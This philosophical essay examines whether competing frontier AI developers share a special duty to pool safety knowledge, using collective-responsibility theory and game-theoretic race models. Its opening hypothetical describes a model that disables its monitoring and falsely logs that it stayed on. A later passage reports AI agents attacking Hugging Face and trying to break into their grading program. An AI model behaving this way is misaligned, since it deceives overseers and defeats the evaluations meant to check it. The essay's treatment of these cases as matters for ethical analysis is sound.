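# Joint responsibility of AI developers for the dangers of the race between them

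## The question and its terms

The competition between companies that build advanced AI raises the question of what each party owes towards reducing a danger that several have created together. Philosophers have long asked similar questions about nations, crowds and corporations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Karl Jaspers, Hannah Arendt and H. D. Lewis wrote about whether the German people as a whole were responsible for Nazi crimes, while the My Lai killings in Vietnam and a series of corporate scandals shaped much of the work of the 1970s and 1980s. Those writers mostly looked back at harm already done. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, and the companies that contribute to the danger could still reduce it.

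A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far. In late 2026 these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies compete with them. These companies are in a race in the sense that each one's speed gives the others a reason to go faster or take less care. The catastrophes at issue are loss of control and very large attacks. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developer never intended and people can no longer stop or correct it. In a very large attack, someone uses an AI system to disable the computers that power grids and hospitals depend on, or to make and release a dangerous pathogen.

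Suppose one of these companies tests a new model before release and discovers that the model switches off its monitoring software during long tasks and falsely records that the software stayed on. The engineers trace the behaviour to a training method that all the leading companies use, so their rivals' models probably share the fault. They also devise a test that exposes the fault and a change in training that mostly removes it. These findings are safety knowledge, which covers how models fail and how to detect and prevent the failures, as distinct from how to make models more capable. The company can repair its own model and keep quiet, or it can tell its rivals. Telling them would save them months of work and might show them something about how the company trains its models.

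If a university laboratory that has never trained a frontier model came across the same failure, most people would think it ought to warn the companies, because it could help prevent a great harm with little sacrifice. The company in the example has that reason too. The dispute is over whether the company also has a reason that the laboratory lacks, because its own racing helped create the danger. If it does, it may have to share the finding even when this requires a sacrifice that would excuse the laboratory from doing so, and other people may be entitled to demand the finding rather than only hope for it.

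### Looking back and looking forward

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for what has happened. If a model escapes its developer's control next year and does serious damage, the inquiry into who caused the damage and who deserves blame will be backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility means being charged with seeing to what should happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to ascribe it to a company is to specify what the company should be doing, not necessarily what it caused. The question about the hidden failure is forward-looking, although the company can be blamed later if it neglects what it was responsible for.

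Philosophers disagree about how far the past determines who must act in the future. David Lyons holds that the United States is responsible for creating opportunities now because it helped cause poverty and racism. Robert Goodin answers that the party that caused a harm sometimes cannot put it right, and that responsibility should go to someone who can discharge it effectively. In the AI case the two approaches tend to identify the same companies, since those that contribute most to the danger also know most about how the models fail. It is therefore easy to conclude that developers must act without noticing whether the reason is their contribution to the danger or their ability to reduce it. The comparison with the laboratory helps separate these reasons because the laboratory has the knowledge without having contributed to the danger.

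Forward-looking responsibility also leaves room for judgement. In the encyclopedia's usage, an obligation requires a particular act, while a responsibility requires a result and leaves the person to decide how to achieve it. A developer can therefore be responsible for making the race less dangerous without being obliged to hand over a particular finding.

### Added-up, shared and collective responsibility

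The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* recounts Michael Zimmerman's example of several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below. With some changes, the example can illustrate three possible meanings of "they are responsible."

If five walkers on a cliff path each kick loose a stone, and each stone dents a different car, each walker is responsible for one dent. The five are responsible for all the dents only in the sense that their separate responsibilities can be added up. If they instead push a boulder that none of them could have moved alone, and it crushes a car, they have shared responsibility, because each is responsible for the same outcome, having acted with the others to produce it. If the five are officers of a walking club whose committee voted to clear the boulder, the club itself may be responsible too. That would be collective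 responsibility, which belongs to the group as a group, and the club could still owe the car's owner compensation after all five officers had left.

Peter French, one of the main defenders of collective responsibility, points out that blaming a group does not by itself imply that each member is to blame, and does not clear any member either. Philosophers also disagree about how shared responsibility divides. Joel Feinberg and Larry May make each person's share depend on how much he or she contributed. Zimmerman thinks that everyone who takes part is ordinarily fully responsible, partly because it seems absurd that someone who is pushing could reduce his own responsibility by inviting more friends to push. It would be similarly odd if each AI developer that entered the race reduced the responsibility of those already in it.

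### A company as a moral agent

When we say that a company owes something, as distinct from its directors or engineers, we treat it as a group agent, meaning a group with a procedure for making decisions and acting on them. French distinguishes an aggregate, which is a collection of people, from a conglomerate, whose identity is more than the list of its members. He looks for three features in groups fit to bear responsibility: mechanisms for choosing a course of action rationally, enforced standards of conduct for members that are stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles through which people exercise certain powers. A frontier developer has all three. Its board or chief executive can decide to delay a model, its staff work under internal rules, and the decision stands after the people who made it leave.

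Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion from a general account of agency. They argue that a group can be an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible for their actions because they are conversable agents (roughly, agents one can reason with), and all such agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do.

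The critics think that groups lack something responsibility requires. R. S. Downie holds that blame presupposes a faulty moral choice, and that only individuals make moral choices. Matthew Baddorf argues that collectives are unsuitable bearers of responsibility because having a mind requires consciousness, which they lack. Control is another difficulty. List and Pettit say that it is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not explain how a group controls anything over and above its members. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver try to supply what is missing by pointing to a group's ability to respond to reasons and act on them.

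The question about the hidden failure can be answered without settling all of this. Most of the difficulties concern blame, whereas forward-looking responsibility requires only a purposeful agent that can act in the world and take responsibility for making things happen. A company that can test a model, discuss the result and decide whether to publish it seems to meet that standard, whether or not it has a mind. Someone who thinks only human beings have duties can read "the company owes" as shorthand for what its directors and executives owe when they use the company's powers, and most of the argument below still holds on that reading.

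Taken together, the competing companies have no board that decides for all of them, no common discipline for their staff, and no role with authority over the whole group. Each would often gain from another's failure, so they show little of what Feinberg calls solidarity, which requires members to take a strong interest in one another's interests. It is also unclear which companies belong to the group, since one a few months behind the leaders might or might not count. As competitors, they therefore look like an unorganised group, meaning one with no common decision procedure, and on French's view such a group cannot be responsible as a group.

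That verdict could change if the companies set up a body with power to bind them, because they would then move some way towards being a conglomerate. Virginia Held denies that a group must be organised before it can be responsible. She argues that even strangers who are together by chance can be responsible, as a group, for failing to organise when they could have prevented a harm.

### Special obligation and general beneficence

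General beneficence is everyone's duty to help others when able, whoever caused the need. A special obligation is a duty that a party has because of its actions or its relationships to others, and that bystanders do not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the familiar examples of duties to friends, relatives, colleagues, fellow citizens and people one has made a promise to.

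Under the usual definitions, the university laboratory does not have a special obligation just because it is unusually well placed to help. In *The Scope of the Objective Agent-Relative*, special obligations depend on a person's "status or acts performed", while natural duties hold regardless of either, and the chapter's classification does not count merely occupying a certain causal position as part of a person's status. Similarly, Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, wants an account of special relationships that excludes "mere causal proximity". So the laboratory's duty to warn, however urgent, remains one of beneficence. The company's duty is more than that only if something it has done, such as joining and sustaining the race, makes it so.

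The wording of a duty does not show whether it is special. In notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jeske observes that a duty of mutual aid can take the form "for any person, if she needs aid and I can give it, I must", and that a duty to keep promises can take the same form, with a promise in place of the need. Jeske also allows that someone could, in principle, have made promises to every moral being. An AI catastrophe could threaten nearly everyone, so a developer's obligation could extend to the whole public and still be special, provided that it arises from something the developer did. The developer would give the finding to its rivals, but would owe this disclosure chiefly to the people in danger.

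In practice, the two kinds of duty differ in how much they can require. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) describes the obligations that seem to come with parenthood or guardianship as "more stringent than our general duties of beneficence towards strangers". A developer's position is closer to that of someone who has dug a hole in a footpath than to a parent's. The digger has to fence off the hole, even when the trouble and expense might excuse a passer-by from doing so. It is much less clear what duties follow when many people have dug without coordinating, and the hole is dangerous only because of their combined digging.

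### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for a joint duty to share can take the form of a short argument:

1. The developers jointly create a hazard.
2. Those who jointly create a hazard owe more towards reducing it than bystanders do.
3. Pooling safety knowledge is a needed means of reducing this hazard.
4. So the developers owe it to those at risk to pool that knowledge, and owe it more strongly than bystanders would.

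A joint hazard is a danger whose size depends on what several parties do, and not on any one of them alone. Several companies can be careless without creating one. Feinberg describes a group of people who all drink too much and drive home, one of whom has an accident. They share a fault, but only the driver who crashed is guilty of the injury, and the others did nothing to make him drive. If AI developers were like these drivers, each skimping on tests for its own reasons, the first premise would fail. That premise requires race-induced risk, which is the part of the total risk that would be absent if the developers were not reacting to each other. How much of this risk exists is an empirical question. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has an obvious motive to shorten its tests, but the effect of that motive would still have to be measured.

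The moral argument depends mostly on the second premise. One can accept that a lone creator of danger has a special obligation and still doubt that each of several contributors has one, especially if each could say that the danger would be nearly as great without its contribution.

For the conclusion to follow, "needed" in the third premise must mean that pooling findings does something that other measures cannot do, or cannot do nearly as well. Developers might make the race safer by slowing down, testing for longer or accepting outside inspection. If one of these would work as well without any exchange of findings, the developers would owe a reduction in the danger but could choose how to achieve it. Pooling would also have to be feasible and permissible.

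The phrase "the developers" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the group, the conclusion assigns a duty to something that may be unable to decide or act. If it refers to each company separately, a defender of the argument has to explain what one company must do when the others refuse to share, since a single company can disclose its own findings but cannot create a pool by itself. Much of the philosophical work on unorganised groups is an attempt to derive what each party must do now from what the parties could do together.

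On the rival position, the separate-responsibility view, each developer is responsible for the safety of its own models and for its own conduct, but not for what its competitors build or release. A developer may still have the same duty to warn as anyone who can prevent a disaster with a modest sacrifice, but on this view taking part in the race adds nothing to that duty.

On both views, the company should tell its rivals about the hidden failure if it would lose nothing by doing so. The disagreement matters in practice when the company would lose, say, half of its lead by telling them. On the separate-responsibility view, the company may keep the finding to itself if that is more than a stranger would have to give up. Someone who accepts the four-step argument will object that the company shouldn't be compared to a stranger, because a stranger did not help create the danger.

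## How racing adds risk that no single developer creates

The argument's first premise, that the developers jointly create a hazard, depends on whether racing causes some of the risk. Two mathematical models show how rivalry could make each developer more dangerous, but they cannot measure how much danger it actually adds. Most of the evidence on that comes from people inside the companies describing their own situation.

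### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as it should with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

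A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The larger the maximum μ, the more capability counts compared with corner-cutting. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

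Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they stay at complete safety.

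When μ and e are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still run a 60% risk. These figures illustrate the formula and are not predictions about real companies. A team without rivals would gain nothing by skimping on safety and would choose complete safety, so all the danger in this model comes from the race.

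In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose there are two teams, with enmity (e) at 1 and the importance of capability (μ) at 2. If neither knows any capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, a team that finds itself weak cuts precautions to compensate, and the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever its rival is close behind, and the risk is 42%. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

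In the model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at one half and μ at 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not justify keeping safety knowledge secret, because the dangerous information in it is about who is ahead. In the model, more safety always means slower development, and no discovery can reduce that trade-off. A company that publishes a safety finding may reveal something about its progress, but Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity.

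### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

One might expect that a sufficiently terrible risk would make competitors stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In his model two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The leader, which deploys first, pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize, V, of which the follower gets a share, S, and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

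- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of D.

In an invented example, the prize is 5, the investment is 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the chance of safety is 90%, and the winner takes everything. The leader's expected loss is 6.5 and the follower's is 10, so each state would rather lead than follow, although both would have lost nothing if neither had deployed. A state with no rival would deploy only for a prize above 12.2, but a state that expects to lose the race if it holds back will deploy for any prize above 1.1. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A prize of 5 falls within it,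 so the two states run a 10% chance of catastrophe that neither would have run alone. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 200 would raise the upper threshold to 23.3 and leave the lower one unchanged.

This result assumes that the catastrophe would hurt both sides equally and be equally likely whoever deploys. Most importantly, it assumes that the rival is about to deploy anyway, so each state compares leading only with following, not with both sides waiting. Yet in Tan's set-up π rises as safety research gets more time, so both sides would be safer if both waited. The separate assumption that the winner takes nearly everything keeps the lower threshold low. If the follower could count on half the prize, no prize would be large enough to make leading more attractive than following.

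As Tan points out, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. How far the leading companies are past that point depends on their expectations, which cannot be derived from the model.

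Companies also differ from Tan's states. Several frontier developers sell their models at the same time, so coming second does not ruin them. A company that caused a disaster short of extinction would face lawsuits and lose customers, and its rivals would not share those losses. Tan shows that a loss falling only on the leader does not cancel out, so it discourages early deployment. The cancellation therefore fits companies best in catastrophes that leave no survivors, because the company responsible would not face lawsuits that its rivals escaped.

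If a competitor believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, D affects the decision again, but now it pushes the competitor to hurry. The value of leading rises by D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe, as the competitor estimates them. If a developer gives its own system a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's 90%, and D is 100, the value of leading rises by 5. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in how Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI justify their part in the race. Each of the three can act on the belief that it is the safest, although at most one can be right.

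### What counts as a firm's own risk

When firms race, each firm's risk of causing a catastrophe depends partly on its rivals. In an invented example, each of three firms would have a 2% risk if it had no rivals. Each rival's racing adds one percentage point, because the firm shortens its tests to keep up, so each firm's risk is 4%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one firm causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%.

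| Situation | Risk from each firm's models | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms that do not react to each other | 2%, 2%, 2% | 5.9% |
| Three firms racing | 4%, 4%, 4% | 11.5% |
| Three firms racing, one of which keeps its own risk at 2% | 2%, 4%, 4% | 9.7% |
| Two firms racing after the third has left | 3%, 3% | 5.9% |

When one firm leaves, the total risk falls by 5.6 percentage points, although that firm's own models carried a risk of only 4%. About 3.7 points come from removing its models, and the other 1.9 from the remaining firms taking more care. This assumes that the remaining firms do become more careful, which someone who thinks a firm's withdrawal changes nothing would deny.

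Every obvious way of dividing the 11.5% risk among the three firms fails. If each firm is responsible only for the 2% risk it would run alone, no firm is responsible for 5.6 points of the total. If each is responsible for the risk its exit would remove, the three shares add up to nearly 17 points, more than the total. If each is responsible for the full 4% risk from its own models, its share includes two points that it would not run without its rivals and leaves out the points it adds to the risk from each rival's models.

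The order in which the firms leave also matters. The first to leave removes 5.6 points, the second 3.9 and the last 2, though all three behaved in the same way.

A firm can also be careful with its own models and still add to the danger by making its rivals less careful. In the third row of the table, one firm resists the pressure and keeps its risk at 2%. This lowers the combined risk by 1.8 percentage points, but its two rivals still try to keep up with it, so each still runs a 4% risk.

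The sizes of these effects depend on the assumption that the firms fail independently. If the same flaw caused every possible failure, all three firms would fail together or not at all. The total risk with three firms would then be 4%, and one firm's exit would lower it to 3%, entirely because of the change in its rivals' behaviour. The developers in the example of the hidden failure all use the same training method, so their situation probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

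### What developers and their employees admit

Real developers resemble the three firms only if they react to each other in this way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

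The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so people at direct rivals gave the same description of their position. Leo Gao of OpenAI added, in a personal comment, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements support the idea that each company's speed keeps the others moving, though they are not admissions that any company has dropped a particular test. If safety research needs time, speed alone can add risk.

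Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. He wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. He argued for acting now because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei warned against treating the attack as the failure of one company, since similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

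Companies that use similar methods would probably meet similar failures even if they were not competing, just as Feinberg's drivers share a fault without influencing each other, so the warning is not an admission that the race caused the incidents. Amodei's remark about commercial incentives is closer to the premise, but it is cautious, and he does not say how large the effect is. Elsewhere in the essay he says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage, which is the pressure that the employees describe.

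In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) made a more direct concession about Anthropic's own strategy. He believes that a leading company has more power to raise safety standards, but he grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This comes closer than anything in the September essay to saying that one developer's success can affect the danger from other developers' models. The concession is credible because he had no obvious reason to make it unless he thought it true.

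The leaders of rival companies quickly supported the September essay. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day "that we need to pace the frontier". Like Amodei, he promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The next day Altman added that companies did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace.

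These replies are limited evidence that the race adds risk, since the newspaper quotes none of the three as saying that his company took less care because of a rival. A chief executive might welcome a common slowdown because he fears slowing down alone, or because he hopes to hold back his competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

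Evidence about developers' conduct is weaker. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems. Tan cites this and the resignations of researchers who complained that release dates were taking priority over safety as signs that companies trade safety for speed. They may be, but a company can neglect safety for reasons unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, so competitive pressure does not always prevent a company from stopping. The evidence makes it likely that racing causes some of the risk, but nobody has shown whether that share is half of the total, as in the example, or a small fraction.

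### Doubts about the danger

Some people reject the premise because they do not believe in the catastrophe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider the danger serious but cite more careful doubts. They refer to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at explosive speed. They also mention the objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

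If the sceptics are right, the percentages in the three-firm example shrink, and a race between companies whose models cannot cause a catastrophe adds no catastrophic risk. But doubts about explosive self-improvement do not rule out a very large attack, which requires only a capable system and someone willing to misuse it. The sceptics have a better case against particular forecasts. For example, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, but this is a judgement that he does not derive from data. Someone who rejects that forecast can still accept that competition makes developers less careful, and conclude that the hazard they jointly create is smaller than Amodei thinks.

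### Whether competition can make AI safer

Another objection is that AI is dangerous but competition does not increase the danger. In Amodei's account of a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes its safety techniques, which its rivals adopt, and attracts good staff by being responsible. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

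That claim is about what happens when a firm joins the race, and the three-firm example shows how large the effect must be. Two racing firms each run a 3% risk, for a total of 5.9%. If a third firm enters and keeps the risk from its own models at 2%, the total will rise unless both rivals come down to about 2%. The new firm's good example must therefore reduce each rival's risk by a full percentage point more than the haste it causes increases it. Amodei describes a plausible way for this to happen, but he has an interest in the answer, and anecdotes about recruitment don't show whether the effect is large enough. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is better evidence, since it came on the day of the essay and concerned a specific precaution. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so Anthropic's example may not fully explain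 the promise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the standard at the "top" is still far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes that a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead. Mowshowitz suggests that, if so, such a company could get much of the benefit without setting the pace.

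Some also argue that safety research needs advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay the remedy along with the danger. Amodei agrees that this was true in the past, and compares a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers have already gained most of the research benefit of racing to build better models.

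### The danger of falling behind

Many supporters of racing accept that it is risky but think that losing would be worse. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if China were ahead, "nothing else would matter". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind such statements. Supporters argue that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. They conclude that a nation's security depends on who gets there first, and they believe that some other nation is racing or soon will be.

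They model the resulting choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture partly because it leaves out the danger that racing creates for the racers themselves. Suppose that each side that races imposes an expected loss of 1.5 on both. A lone racer now gets 2.5 and the other side gets −1.5, while two racers get −1 each. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 by holding back if the other side holds back, and −1 rather than −1.5 by racing if the other side races. This makes the problem one of assurance, in which each side needs a reason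 to believe that the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

In the game just described, a side that holds back prevents the loss that its own racing would have caused, whereas in Tan's model its restraint prevents nothing because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system instead. So a company that says it must keep up can defend itself only if it is right that its rivals would race anyway. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is true even of China, the most cited rival, which in their view does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

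*Against racing to AGI* is not independent evidence that racing sacrifices safety, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base that claim on earlier work, including that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. They also wrote in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. By a race, they meant a contest in which the aim of reaching AGI first is the main driver of a competitor's decisions. A broader sense applies to the companies here, because companies can push each other to move faster while each is mainly trying to win customers.

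A company that fears falling behind usually fears that a less careful developer will take its place. That may be a good reason to race, but racing still adds to the danger if it makes rivals less careful. Someone who thinks that falling behind would be worse can therefore accept the first premise and argue that the developers were justified in creating the hazard.

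## Held on blaming an unorganised group for not acting together

If each developer's haste makes the others more dangerous, it seems the developers should do something about it together. French holds that they cannot be responsible as a group, because nobody decides for all of them. Virginia Held had already argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a group can be responsible even if nobody decides for it. Her paper is about strangers who could prevent a harm together and do not.

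Held defines a random collection, in a passage Schwenkenbecher (2022) quotes in *Collective inaction, omission, and non-action*, as a set of people who share some characteristic that distinguishes them from everyone else but who have no method of deciding what to do beyond those that all people have. The passengers in a railway carriage, for example, can talk to one another but have no chair or voting rules. The frontier developers also fit the definition. They are distinguished by training the most capable models, and they have no method of deciding what to do beyond the negotiation open to any companies.

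### Two rescues that never happen

In one of Held's cases, passengers on a subway train watch one person strangle another. In *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, Schmid (2016) retells it as a beating by someone much stronger than any other passenger. Anyone who stepped in alone would be in danger. Two people who coordinated even slightly could stop the attack, but nobody moves.

Held's first conclusion is that we can hold a random collection responsible for not acting together, but only if the necessary action is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome is "clearly favorable" (quoted in Doan, *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*). The passengers' case meets both conditions, since anyone can see that two of them should pull the attacker away and that this would probably work.

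In the other case, a man lies trapped and bleeding, and the bystanders can free him only by working together. They argue over the method until he bleeds to death, as Petersson (2007) recounts in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*. No method was obvious, so Held's first conclusion does not apply. Her second conclusion is that such a collection of people can still be responsible for "failing to transform itself into an organized group capable of taking action" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The bystanders could have tossed a coin to choose a method, or let whoever knew some first aid decide.

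In a passage that Schmid quotes, Held allows that every bystander may be responsible for not trying to organise the others, while none is responsible for failing to do what an organised group should have done.

Held extends the point to politics. Someone may think it obvious that a political system has to change but not know what should be done to change it. According to the passage in Doan, Held thinks that this person may consider himself responsible for the failure of his random collection to become a group that can decide such questions. So the second conclusion also applies only if it is obvious that some joint action is necessary, even if it is not obvious which.

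Held also requires that people know what they are doing. In her example, someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for killing an occupant he did not know about, but someone who rings a doorbell that a stranger has wired to a bomb is not. A developer whose training method had a flaw that nobody could have detected would be like the person who rings the doorbell. But developers whose own leaders have warned about the race cannot claim that nobody could have known about the risk it adds.

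### What each member answers for

In Held's view, if a random collection is responsible for failing to do something, every member is responsible for that failure, though perhaps "in significantly different proportions". When she returned to the subject in 1998, she wrote that the responsibility of such a collection is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024), in *On Collective Responsibility*, calls that wording careless, because it suggests that each onlooker has less to answer for when there are more onlookers. But the proportions could depend on what each member knew or was able to do, rather than on the number of members. A developer with an excellent safety team would then answer for more than a newcomer, however many companies there were.

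Held also declines to say that everyone who meets her conditions deserves blame, though Petersson notes that she mentions this further step. He uses "responsible" in a fuller sense, in which a responsible party deserves blame or some other moral sanction for something it did intentionally, so he is more reluctant than Held to apply the word to loose groups.

Schmid doubts that every member is always to blame for the group's failure. He imagines a passenger who calls the police and then asks the others to help her stop the attack, but they avoid her eye. The police arrive at the next station, after the victim has suffered injuries that two people could have prevented. The passengers failed to act as a group, and she belongs to that group, because the others should have acted with her. Yet it seems wrong to give her even a small share of the blame.

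Held's second conclusion fits this passenger better than her first. If the failure is not trying to organise the others, the passenger did not commit it. Schmid objects that this failure belongs to individuals, so it does not explain how the collection itself could be responsible for not stopping the attack. That objection matters less for the developers, because the practical question is what each company should do now. A company could fairly compare itself to the passenger if it had offered its findings to its rivals on reasonable terms and received no reply. An essay by its chief executive in favour of cooperation would not be enough, because the passenger asked particular people to do a particular thing with her.

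Larry May took up the subject in 1990 with a case about bystanders and a drowning child. According to Fyfe, May's account was new in focusing on a responsibility, shared by individuals, to intervene against a harm rather than a responsibility to refrain from interfering. May also says that inaction is collective only if, in some sense, the group as such failed to act. Schwenkenbecher explains that May's *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a collective omission, the group chooses not to act. In collective inaction, people who could have acted as a group fail to do so without having decided together not to act.

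If the heads of the leading companies met and agreed to keep their safety findings to themselves, that would be a collective omission. More likely, each company deliberately withholds some of its findings, and the companies have never considered as a group whether to share them. Schwenkenbecher argues, against May, that deliberate individual omissions like these can produce collective inaction.

Schwenkenbecher's own test is that a group has failed to act if a joint action was feasible and each member had sufficient reason to contribute, or others could reasonably expect the members to do it. She counts a reason as sufficient if the reasons against are no stronger. Suppose a company would lose half its lead by joining an exchange of findings. Defenders and opponents of the separate-responsibility view disagree about whether it would then have sufficient reason to join, so this part of the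 test cannot settle their dispute. Schwenkenbecher adds that a whole group can fail to act when only one member holds back, which could easily happen among five or six companies.

### Whether an unorganised group can fail to act

Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that Held's groups are less random than she claims. According to Petersson, Bates observed that the people in her cases face the same challenge, can communicate, discuss what they might do, and all have at least an informal way of deciding. Held can answer that her definition excludes only special methods of deciding, and everyone can talk. The bystanders around the bleeding man could talk, but talking did not help them decide.

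Even if Bates is right, his objection does little to excuse the developers. It limits Held's conclusions to people who face a common problem and can discuss it, and the developers meet both conditions. They are few, they know one another, and their leaders answer one another in public, so they are a less random group than the passengers on Held's train.

David Copp published a more serious objection in 1991. He holds that a collective cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the characteristics that collective action requires. If so, strangers who have not organised themselves have not failed at anything as a group, though each may have failed as an individual. A critic could then accuse OpenAI or Google of failing to cooperate, but could not accuse "the developers" as a group of anything further.

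*Collective Obligations and Collective Responsibility* (2019) suggests that the best reply is to ground a group's obligations and blameworthiness in demands on its individual members. In its example, fifteen children are drifting out to sea on air mattresses, and each of the three adults present can swim out and catch one. Three separate rescues would leave twelve children in the water. If the adults could save more by working together, morality requires more of them than that each rescue one child. A developer that repairs only its own model is much like an adult who brings back one child. On this reply, "the developers should pool their findings" can be true because of demands on the individual companies, each of which is able to act.

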